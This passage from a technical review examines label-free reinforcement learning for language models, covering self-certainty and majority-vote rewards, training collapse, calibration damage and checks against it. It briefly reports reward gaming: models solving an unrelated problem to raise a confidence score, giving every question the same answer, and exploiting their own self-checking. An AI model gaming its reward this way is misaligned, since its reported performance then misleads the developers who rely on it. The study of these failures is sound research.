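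A scorer that changes during training probably doesn't prevent this in general. The current model also gives easy text a high score, so adding a solved problem could still raise the score. Zhao and colleagues saw something very similar with Qwen2.5-7B before they changed its settings. Even though the scorer was changing, the model would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and it did this more as training went on.

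Later studies also found collapse when the scorer changed during training. The table compares runs by the approximate number of outputs the model had produced, because the size of a training step varied.

| Run | Reward | Outputs produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52,000 | Still above its starting accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 61,000 | Below its starting accuracy |
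| Jin and colleagues, DeepSeek 1.5B | Self-certainty | 205,000 | Down to 9.3% on LiveCodeBench |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Majority vote | 510,000 | Collapsed |

Zhao and colleagues' main run was about a tenth as long as the run in which He and colleagues saw collapse under the most stable settings. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes, which was still short by comparison, and found that self-certainty held steady while an entropy reward declined. Their evidence supports stability over one or two passes through 7,500 problems. Two of them, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, also co-wrote the programming study, which describes collapse as apparently inevitable.

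Run length doesn't explain the difference between the first two rows. Both groups used the same model, problems, reward, prompt and drift penalty, yet Zhang and colleagues' model had fallen below its starting accuracy by step 60. The learning rate may have made the difference. Zhao and colleagues gradually reduced theirs during the run, which would have limited any late decline. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse at a learning rate of 0.000003, but trained well at 0.000001. If a change that small can decide the outcome, a developer can't count on a published result holding for a run with slightly different settings.

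The choice of reward doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, both entropy rewards caused Qwen2.5-3B to collapse by step 40, while self-certainty only made its performance decline. But on the two Qwen3 models, the entropy rewards gave better results than self-certainty.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues conclude that all these methods eventually fail, whatever the settings. Their case is strong for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on thousands of mathematics problems, at least with majority vote. But their own results include exceptions. The same model didn't collapse on 128 problems, and the DeepSeek model didn't collapse on the full set. In one-pass runs, self-certainty stayed stable with any number of samples, though it brought little improvement. Mathematical Qwen models improved with self-certainty in the 80-step runs of Zhang and colleagues, and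 with majority vote (though not with self-certainty) in those of Rahman and colleagues. These results leave the claim unproved, but they don't disprove it, because any of the runs might have collapsed later.

The theorem about sharpening doesn't imply that accuracy must collapse, either. If a model settled on its original majority answers, as the theorem predicts, it would be as accurate as its original majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single output. Accuracy can fall almost to zero only if majority answers that were right become wrong, and the theorem's assumptions rule that out.

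Collapse depends on how training on some questions affects the answers to others. This effect can correct wrong majority answers early in training and replace right ones later, when a habit such as giving every question the same answer spreads. Whether it spreads seems to depend on the model's earlier training, the number of problems and the training settings, and nobody has yet shown that it must spread under every combination of these.

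## What does the training do to calibration?

Suppose a model assigns calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible answers to a question. If the model samples its answer, it chooses each one with the same probability that the answer is right, so its expected accuracy is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. If it always gave the first answer, its expected accuracy would be 0.60. Sharpening can therefore raise accuracy by 14 points without teaching the model anything about the question.

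People also read the model's confidence from these probabilities, and sharpening changes that reading from 0.6 to 1. One way to score a confidence *c* is by its squared error, $(c-z)^2$, where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Glenn Brier proposed this penalty for weather forecasts in 1950. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

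The change that improved the answers made the confidence worse, since with *p* at 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 for a confidence of 1.

The trouble is that the same distribution determines which answers the model gives and shows people how likely those answers are to be right. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely should say "rain" every time if the only options are "rain" and "no rain", but should still say 60% when asked for a probability.

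### Proper scoring rules

In the formula above, $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when *c* equals *p*. The average penalty is therefore lowest for someone who reports the probability they hold. A penalty with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is another. It averages 0.67 nats for a confidence of 0.6 in this example, and is infinite for anyone who is certain and wrong.

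Some natural penalties are not proper. For answers that are right 60% of the time, the absolute error, $|c-z|$, averages 0.48 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a confidence of 1, so it rewards overstating confidence.

Philosophers have used scoring rules to explain why people shouldn't change their confidence for no reason. In 1971 David Lewis called an inductive method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Someone who is 60% confident and judges accuracy by squared error is immodest in this sense. They would expect a move to either 70% or 50% to add 0.01 to their penalty. But they can expect evidence to lower it. If a check would leave them either 90% or 30% confident, with equal probability, their expected penalty is 0.15 with the check and 0.24 without it.

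Label-free training raises confidence, but nothing in the reward ties that increase to an increase in accuracy. The training may also make the answer more likely to be right, as when other questions in the batch correct a wrong majority, and in that case some of the added confidence is warranted.

Someone with badly mistaken probabilities would also expect to lose by changing them, so the argument can't show that the starting model's confidence was worth preserving. That confidence was worth preserving only if the model was already calibrated.

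There is some reason to expect pretrained models to be calibrated, because pretraining penalises them with the log score. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that these models should be calibrated over the meanings of their answers if they can predict from the question alone how those answers will be distributed. The argument doesn't cover models trained by reinforcement learning. It also doesn't cover answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, since a model often can't predict what answer the reasoning will produce.

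Reinforcement learning replaces the log score with something closer to the absolute error. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives answer *i* and $p_i$ is the probability that this answer is right, the average reward under an answer key is $\sum_i q_i p_i$, which is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. Rewards based on votes create the same incentive, so replacing votes with an answer key doesn't by itself remove the pressure towards overconfidence.

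### A shift in confidence or a loss of information

If training raises the average vote share of a model's majority answers from 0.60 to 1.00 and their accuracy from 60% to 62%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 0.38.

How much this damages calibration depends on whether training preserves the order of the confidences. Suppose the original vote shares were 0.80 on half the questions and 0.40 on the other half. If training moves them to 0.99 and 0.97, a developer can still map them back to useful probabilities, but if it moves them all to 1.00, the developer can no longer use them to tell the two groups apart. In practice, the difference between 0.99 and 0.97 is easy to lose, since it is about one vote in 64.

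The usual correction for a general shift is temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. For example, if training squared the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rescaled them, the first would become 0.78, and a temperature of 2 would bring it back to 0.6.

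Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) measured the shift and the loss of discrimination separately in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. In each of five rounds, their model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers for two passes. The training used no reward or vote, so it treated every answer as correct. They tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from other sources and measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option's letter.

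The starting model was right 57.3% of the time with an average confidence of 96.3%. It was so overconfident that almost any change that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it before training, using known answers to fit a temperature of about 10.5, and applied the same temperature after training.

| | Before training | After five rounds |
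|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |

After training, average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. The fall in AUROC was within the noise, so the overall ranking of answers hardly changed. But the model got about 96 of its 120 most confident answers right, down from 104. Users would be most likely to accept these answers without checking.

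### Where the sharpening comes from

Training a model on its own answers doesn't necessarily raise its confidence. Sumit and colleagues point out that if the training examples are exact samples from the model's distribution, the expected update is zero. Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training on a sample of the first answer raises that answer's logit by 0.4 units, and training on a sample of either other answer lowers it by 0.6. The first answer makes up 60% of the samples, so the average change is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$.

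Sumit and colleagues' standard procedure departed from this ideal by dropping the least likely tokens at each sampling step and by training twice on the single answer drawn for each question. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. When they kept all the tokens and trained for one pass, entropy stayed flat, although they ran that version only a single time. In that run, the model's multiple-choice confidence drifted 7.3 points below accuracy, so steady entropy in the generated answers did not guarantee steady confidence on the test.

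With a majority-vote reward, the expected update points towards the winning answer. In the same example, only samples of the first answer earn a reward, so its logit rises by $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ units on average. Rewards for certainty create a similar imbalance whenever they favour outputs that are already likely. Sharpening in label-free training therefore comes from the reward, not only from careless sampling.

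One of Sumit and colleagues' variants, which trained the model only on the more confident half of its answers, comes closer to a confidence reward. The model's confidence ended 4.6 points above its accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when it trained on a random half for the same number of steps. They ran the confident-half version only once, but the calculation also predicts overconfidence.

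### Results that seem to disagree

Zhao and colleagues report a more encouraging result for Intuitor. They trained with either self-certainty or known answers as the reward, then compared the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on MATH-500. Average self-certainty rose with both rewards, but self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones best after Intuitor. They measured this separation with the Mann–Whitney test, which, like AUROC, depends only on how often a right answer outranks a wrong one.

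This result is about discrimination, so calibration could still be worse. Self-certainty isn't a probability, so we would have to convert an average score into one before comparing it with an accuracy of 61%. The test also pools answers to different problems, so the separation may partly reflect how hard the problems are, as in the study by Legrand and colleagues.

In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model's confidence could improve its calibration. They generated ten outputs per question, ranked them by the model's confidence in the final answer's tokens, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 2's answer-token probabilities fell from 0.161 to 0.051.

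However, the model was already right on 97% of these questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.03 of the original 0.161. At least 0.13 must have come from confidence that was too low, so a reward that raised confidence suited this model. On GSM8K, ECE barely changed, going from 0.122 to 0.125 for Gemma and from 0.429 to 0.419 for a Qwen model. Training on the same confidence rankings with a different algorithm raised Gemma's ECE on ARC Easy to 0.188.

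Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Accuracy* that models become more overconfident as they repeatedly revise their own answers. They measured token probabilities on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In most of their experiments, they only prompted the model to try again, and the fine-tuned versions learned from an outside dataset, so this is weak evidence about what self-training does.

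### Overconfidence after training with an answer key

Self-training with an answer key can also harm calibration. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied STaR, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. They describe the harm to calibration as severe, and suggest that a model trained only on successes never learns to recognize failures.

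In their results, calibration clearly worsened for only one of six models. ECE on the MATH problems rose from 0.093 to 0.273 for Qwen3-4B, while for the other five it changed by 0.023 or less, sometimes for the better. Qwen3-4B's AUROC also rose, from 0.676 to 0.765, so its confidence became more informative about which of its answers were correct even though it was less calibrated.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with ground-truth rewards and tested it on five sets of competition problems. The next table shows their averages alongside the other results. Arrows point from the starting model's result to the trained model's.

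| Study and model | Training | Confidence measured | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumit and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Own answers, unfiltered | Token probability, after temperature scaling | 0.074 → 0.090 | 0.711 → 0.704 |
| Yeom and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Own answers, filtered with an answer key | Probability of "yes, correct" | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 |
| Yeom and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Own answers, filtered with an answer key | Probability of "yes, correct" | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 |
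| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Ground-truth reward | Token probability | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Ground-truth reward | Stated confidence | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE fell after training with the ground-truth reward, but Ma and colleagues argue that this hides growing overconfidence, because higher accuracy by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also measured error only where confidence exceeded accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their definition, it can't exceed ECE, but for token probability it does. They probably averaged over only the overconfident answers, in which case those answers became more overconfident even as overall error fell. AUROC also dropped, and after training the model's stated confidence was barely better than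 chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, in an overconfident model, increasing accuracy conflicts with reducing calibration error. They assume that right outputs have higher confidence on average than wrong ones, so making right outputs more frequent raises average confidence. But the proof compares confidence with a fixed accuracy, even though the same update raises accuracy too.

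Suppose the model is right with probability *p* on a question, and the average score is *d* higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. A small training step then raises accuracy in proportion to $p(1-p)$ and confidence in proportion to $p(1-p)d$. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, *d* can't exceed 1, so confidence can't rise faster than accuracy. For overconfidence to grow, training must also raise the scores of individual outputs, which their theoretical model leaves out. Real training does this, because it makes the tokens of rewarded outputs more probable.

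### How much of the damage comes from self-generated rewards?

None of these results can separate the effect of a self-generated reward from that of reinforcement learning in general. That would require training the same model on the same questions for equally long with each kind of reward, then measuring the calibration of the same kind of confidence on new questions. Zhao and colleagues come close to this training setup, but they compare discrimination rather than calibration.

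Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, provide a partial comparison for stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions and state its confidence, with a squared-error penalty on the stated number. They used known answers to determine what counted as right in one version and the majority vote in another.

| Qwen3-4B | ECE on AMC | ECE on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
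| Before training | 0.383 | 0.739 | 20.4% |
| Majority vote as the label | 0.158 | 0.595 | 26.7% |
| Known answers as the label | 0.054 | 0.004 | 47.9% |

Training with the known answers improved calibration far more than training with the majority vote. But those answers came from the benchmark itself, so the model may have memorised them, and its ECE of 0.004 is weak evidence of calibration on new questions. The majority-vote version was still better calibrated than the starting model. So a self-generated label can reduce overconfidence if the model starts out overconfident enough and the training penalises it.

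When confidence is measured by vote share, training with an answer key and training on the majority vote differ more clearly on the training questions. An answer key pushes the samples towards unanimity on the right answer, where full confidence is justified. A majority vote can make them unanimous on a wrong answer, as in the run by He and colleagues on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. On new questions, where no key is available, both kinds of training can leave a model overconfident.

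### Correcting the temperature without labels

Fitting a temperature normally requires known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, instead choose a temperature that brings the post-trained model's confidence closer to the pretrained model's, using only questions on which the two give the same answer. On those questions both are right or both are wrong, so the same confidence can suit both. Where they disagree, the post-trained model is often right, and the pretrained model's confidence is too low a target. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that adding back a moderate share of the disagreements can improve calibration, but adding back nearly all of them loses much of the benefit.

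This approach assumes that the pretrained model is calibrated on the questions where the two models agree, which may not be true even if it is calibrated overall. If the models tend to agree on easier questions, the pretrained model may be underconfident on them.

Sumit and colleagues tried a simpler correction. After each round, they set the temperature so that the model's predictions had the same average entropy as the calibrated starting model's. The table shows the results after five rounds. The focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. For the last row, they replaced half of the model's answers with correct ones from the dataset.

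| Training | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC | ECE, original temperature | ECE, entropy-matched temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass per round | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Half correct answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

The correction worked well when training had made the model underconfident. After standard self-training, neither the correction nor a new temperature fitted to known answers improved ECE, which was 0.089 with the new temperature. Temperature therefore explains less of the damage in that case than the paper's title suggests. Adjusting the temperature also doesn't reliably restore the ranking among the most confident answers.

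Entropy matching also needs known answers once, to calibrate the starting model. It then assumes that accuracy stays about the same, as it did throughout these experiments. Successful label-free training breaks this assumption by raising accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, a model restored to its old entropy will probably be underconfident. If training collapses and accuracy falls to 5%, the same correction will restore the confidence the model had when it was right half the time.

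### Training the stated confidence

Another option is to leave the answer probabilities alone and train the model to state its confidence more accurately. Zhang, Peng and colleagues do this with their main method, TTCL, which rewards the two uses of confidence separately. The majority vote rewards the reasoning and the answer. A second reward applies only to the stated confidence and is highest when it equals the answer's vote share. For 17 × 24, the model would learn to answer 408 more often while still stating "62%".

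The vote shares come from a stored record that starts with the untrained model's votes and changes by only 1% per pass through the questions. Without this record, the shares would rise as the answers converged, and the stated confidence would rise with them towards 100%. Qwen3-4B's ECE fell from 0.155 to 0.029 on MATH-500, and from 0.859 to 0.155 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. When the confidence target was instead 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, ECE on Natural Questions was 0.836.

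Zhang, Peng and colleagues prove that the error in their training objective is at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average difference between an answer's vote share and its true probability of being right. The guarantee is therefore weak when vote shares are inaccurate. If they are off by 0.4 on average, the bound is 0.8, which rules out very little. Measuring $\epsilon$ also requires known answers.

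Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use the model's judgement of its own answers instead. Their method, SECL, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model gives the probability that the answer is correct, the P(True) score.
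3. The copy scores several alternative answers in the same way, because models tend to approve of whatever they are shown. The program lowers the first score if the alternatives do well too.
4. If the result differs from the stated confidence by more than one digit, an update moves the stated confidence a small step towards it.

The program runs these updates only when the type of question seems to have changed. Hedna and colleagues tested it on 2,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions.

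| Model | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the P(True) target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78%, but AUROC also fell on three of the four models. A score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones can have a low ECE only if it stays fairly close to the overall accuracy. After this training, Gemma's confidence would be a better guide to how often it is right, but not to which of its answers to check.

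SECL assumes that models judge answers better than they produce them. Hedna and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether an answer is valid. This supports the assumption, but it doesn't imply that P(True) is calibrated. For Qwen2.5-3B, P(True) was worse than the confidence the model already stated, and SECL brought no improvement. Hedna and colleagues chose their four models because P(True) was the better score for them, and checking that requires known answers.

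Training on the wrong target can make calibration worse. In SECL, replacing P(True) with the vote share among ten samples, with everything else unchanged, raised Llama 3.2-3B's ECE to 0.432, two and a half times that of the untrained model. Vote shares worked well as a target in TTCL, so neither signal is dependable everywhere. Vote shares may have worked poorly in SECL because three of its four question sets were multiple-choice. A small model's samples can easily agree on a wrong option, while wrong answers to open questions tend to differ from one another.

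### Do these repairs meet the bootstrapping objection?

A model's confidence signals can conflict with each other, whereas Roxanne's gauge could not conflict with a belief she had copied from it. If a model states 90% confidence in its answers but its P(True) score for them averages 30%, at least one of the two signals is miscalibrated. The developer can tell this without an answer key, but can't tell which signal is wrong.

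SECL always trains the stated confidence towards P(True). This makes the two signals agree more closely whichever was right, so a developer who took their agreement as evidence of calibration would be reasoning as Roxanne did. In the experiment with vote shares, both runs moved the stated confidence towards its target, but one ended with an ECE of 0.050 and the other with 0.432. Telling the two outcomes apart required the known answers.

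As with pseudo-labels, the objection no longer holds if the developer has already tested the target signal on labelled questions. The same reasoning justifies using a temperature taken from a calibrated starting model, as long as its assumptions about accuracy hold. But self-training can make those assumptions false, and the model's own signals may not show this.

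## How much outside checking is needed?

If a model answers 398 to 17 × 24 in all eight samples, a check is useful only if it can reject 398. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly in order of how much information each brings from outside the model.

| Check | What comes from outside | Can it reject an answer that all the samples share? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Nothing | No |
| Rephrased question | A new wording | Only if the new wording changes the model's answer |
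| The model checks its own answer | Instructions for checking | Only if the checking doesn't repeat the error |
| Purchased labels | Right answers to some questions | Yes, on those questions |
| Calibration reward | Right answers to all the training questions | Yes |
| Program or proof checker | A verdict on every output | Yes, within the limits of what it tests |

### Cross-checks within the model

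*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token, to decide how much a majority vote should count. It averages the hidden states within each of eight outputs to get one point per output, then measures how far apart the points lie and in how many directions they spread. Eight points can spread in at most seven directions, and *SpeCal* gives more weight to votes from groups that spread widely in about three. Tang, Zhu and colleagues assume that nearly identical outputs offer little to compare, and that outputs scattered in every direction share no common reasoning. Within a group, an output counts for more if it lies along the main directions of the other seven.

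These weights multiply the advantages that the vote already produced. They are never negative, so if the majority answer is 398, the update still favours 398. The program also rescales the group weights across each batch, so halving all of them would change nothing.

The method still improved results. On six sets of math problems, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 42.7% after training with majority vote, 45.6% with the added weights and 46.7% with known answers. A Llama model fine-tuned by DeepSeek averaged 47.9%, 50.3% and 51.1% under the same three conditions. Choosing which votes to learn from can apparently help a good deal, even when the developer cannot overturn any of them.

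In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each problem with a new story but the same answer. The model in training answers both versions, and its majority answer to each serves as the pseudo-label for the other. Suppose its majority answer is 398 to "What is 17 × 24?" but 408 to a question about 24 boxes of 17 pencils. Neither answer earns a reward, because each is graded against the other, even though 408 is correct. The disagreement shows that at least one majority answer is wrong, but not which one.

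Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on GSM8K after training on the MATH problems with ordinary majority vote, and 93.7% after training with this cross-check. Most of that gain came from the extra wordings, since ordinary voting on both versions reached 93.5%. The cross-check kept training stable on MATH, but the model still collapsed on a set of about 14,000 harder problems. One likely reason is that a model can also pass this check by giving every question the same answer. In one example, a model trained on ordinary majority vote correctly worked out 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer.

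Another version of the method takes its pseudo-labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. It stayed stable on both sets, even though it uses no outside information. It did less well when Tang and colleagues tested it, averaging 40.9% and 46.1% on their two models, below ordinary majority vote on both.

### When checking is easier than solving

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 6 and 25 can reach 94 with 25 × 4 − 6. Four numbers can form 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), but checking one takes only three calculations.

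He and colleagues used Countdown puzzles to test whether a model can supply its own reward by checking its own answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. After the model proposed an expression, a second prompt asked it to judge, true or false, whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target.

The paper is unclear about which function supplied the training reward. In one sentence, He and colleagues say they computed reward scores with a ground-truth scoring function, a short program that evaluates the expression. But other details show that the reward came from the model's own verdict. They call that verdict the "proxy reward used during training" and compare it with a separate run that used ground-truth rewards. They also report how often the reward was correct, which would have been 100% throughout if the program had supplied it.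 They must have used the program to train the comparison model and to measure accuracy.

Self-checking worked much better than rewarding the average log-probability of an output's tokens. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checking. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%.

This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a checker that always answered "true" would be right exactly as often as the solver, and its accuracy would rise whenever the solver improved. But such a checker would give every output the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from it. The share of correct solutions kept rising throughout, so the verdicts probably still carried some information.

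The method also depends on how well the model follows instructions. The smaller base model learned only with the more detailed of two checking prompts, the one that told it not to look for a new expression. The instruction-tuned version learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

### Is self-checking still bootstrapping?

He and colleagues class self-checking as an external reward, and argue that external checks remain just as reliable when the model improves. That is true when the checker is a program that evaluates expressions. But when the model checks its own answers, training can change how it checks them as well as how it solves problems.

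Whether self-checking repeats Roxanne's mistake with the petrol gauge depends on how the model checks. Suppose it gets 398 because it miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58. If it checks by multiplying again, it will probably get 398 again and approve the answer. This is little better than Roxanne looking at her gauge again, because both attempts use the same ability.

The model could instead use an old bookkeeping test called casting out nines, which adds the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left. Here 17 gives 8 and 24 gives 6. Multiplying 8 × 6 gives 48, which reduces to 12 and then 3, so the right answer must also reduce to 3. But 398 reduces to 20 and then 2, so it must be wrong. A model could find this error however confident it was in 398, because the test doesn't use 17 × 4. The test does miss some wrong answers, such as 480.

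A single system can therefore have two abilities that make different errors, and one can provide evidence about the other. The evidence is strong if the checker accepts most right answers and few wrong ones. Shared parameters and shared training text make shared errors more likely, and training rewards any wrong answer that the checker accepts. A developer has to use known answers to find out how often the checker accepts wrong ones. Someone who decided that the checker was reliable because it approved most of the model's answers would be bootstrapping again.

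### What a few labels can do

Suppose a developer draws 50 of a model's 10,000 answers at random, and an expert finds that 30 are right. The estimated accuracy is 60%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

so the usual 95% margin is about 14 points either way. This is a rough estimate, but it is enough to refute a claim that the model is right 95% of the time. If that claim were true, the chance of finding 30 or fewer right answers would be about one in ten trillion. The margin would be almost the same for ten million answers, as long as the selection was random.

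Measuring accuracy precisely takes many more labels. A margin of error of 3 points requires about 1,000 labels, and a margin of 1 point requires about 9,200. With 50 labels, a developer would notice accuracy falling from 60% to 5%, but couldn't tell whether it had risen by two points.

A given number of labels achieves less when used as training data, because each one directly corrects only one question. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies which labels to collect, and measures a label's value by how much it would change the advantages.

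| Answer | Outputs | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 408 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 418 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If the eight advantages in each column are the coordinates of a point, the two points are 5.3 apart, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight outputs were right, the right label would give them all an advantage of zero, and the points would be only 2.8 apart. A label is therefore most useful on a question that the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

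Nobody can calculate this distance before obtaining the label, so their method, CARE, predicts it. CARE trains two small classifiers on the labels obtained so far. They use hidden states, output lengths and votes to estimate whether a pseudo-label is right and, if it isn't, how many of the other answers are right. CARE then keeps the pseudo-labels that look most reliable, obtains labels for the doubtful questions where a label looks most valuable, and discards the rest.

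Wang and colleagues allowed labels for 20% of the training questions, or about 3,400 of the 17,000 in each pass. The next table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no labels | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% labels, chosen by the spread of the votes | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
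| 20% labels, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between majority vote and full labelling. The same number of labels produced almost no improvement when chosen at random or by the spread of the votes. Divided votes show only where a model is unsure, so they miss its confident errors. Classifiers trained on known answers can learn some of the signs of those errors.

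But CARE's advantage may come less from better choices than from discarding doubtful pseudo-labels, which the two other 20% methods keep. Both of those methods did better when they trained on the labelled questions alone, so the votes on the remaining 80% were hurting training. Wang and colleagues also found that majority-vote training stayed stable when they used the answer key to remove only the wrong pseudo-labels. Wrong votes may do little damage in the first few steps, as Wilson and colleagues found, but they seem to be a main cause of later collapse.

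### Rewarding honest confidence

With an answer key for all the training questions, a developer can also train the model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, and give it the reward

$$r = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at full confidence earns 1. A wrong one earns −1 at full confidence but only −0.04 at 20% confidence.

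They prove that this reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability of being right. This follows from the formula for squared error in the previous section. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence to state for an answer is $p$, the probability that it is right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers more likely to be right.

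The log score wouldn't work in place of the squared error, even though it is also proper, because the model would sometimes do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0.

The theorem describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the new reward cut the expected calibration error on these questions from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. Much of the benefit carried over, but the model was still far from calibrated.

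The proof holds for any source of *z*, including a majority vote. In that case *p* would be the probability of matching the vote, and a model whose samples all gave the answer 398 would receive the full reward for stating 398 with 100% confidence.

### Programs and proof checkers

A program can sometimes judge an answer without an answer key. It can test a proposed integral numerically at sample points, run code on test cases or check every step of a formal proof. He et al. describe several systems trained on the results of such checks. LADDER learns to solve integrals, and Absolute Zero learns from programming tasks it generates itself. AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematics problems that a computer had translated into formal language.

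Verdicts from external checks don't depend on the model's confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same verdict even after training has made the model more certain of it. This is the main reason He and colleagues expect external rewards to keep working in longer training, although their experiment tested only self-checking on a single puzzle.

A program that checks answers can catch only the errors it tests for. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement because the formal translation of the problem dropped a condition. Training can make such failures more common, since the model is rewarded for passing the check even when its answer is wrong. And no program can check most answers about history or medicine.

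### The labels behind label-free training

Researchers who leave labels out of the reward often use them elsewhere. In the Co-rewarding experiments, Zhang and colleagues monitored training with 5,000 MATH questions whose answers they knew. Wang and colleagues aim for the most accurate checkpoint, or saved version of the model, which they can identify only by scoring the checkpoints against known answers. Tang and colleagues varied four settings, and their default values scored best on the same six benchmarks they used for their main results. Averages ranged from 44.1% to 45.6%, so even the worst settings beat majority vote by 1.4 points. Researchers also use known answers when they choose a starting model, because they learned from scored benchmarks that some Qwen models respond well to this training.

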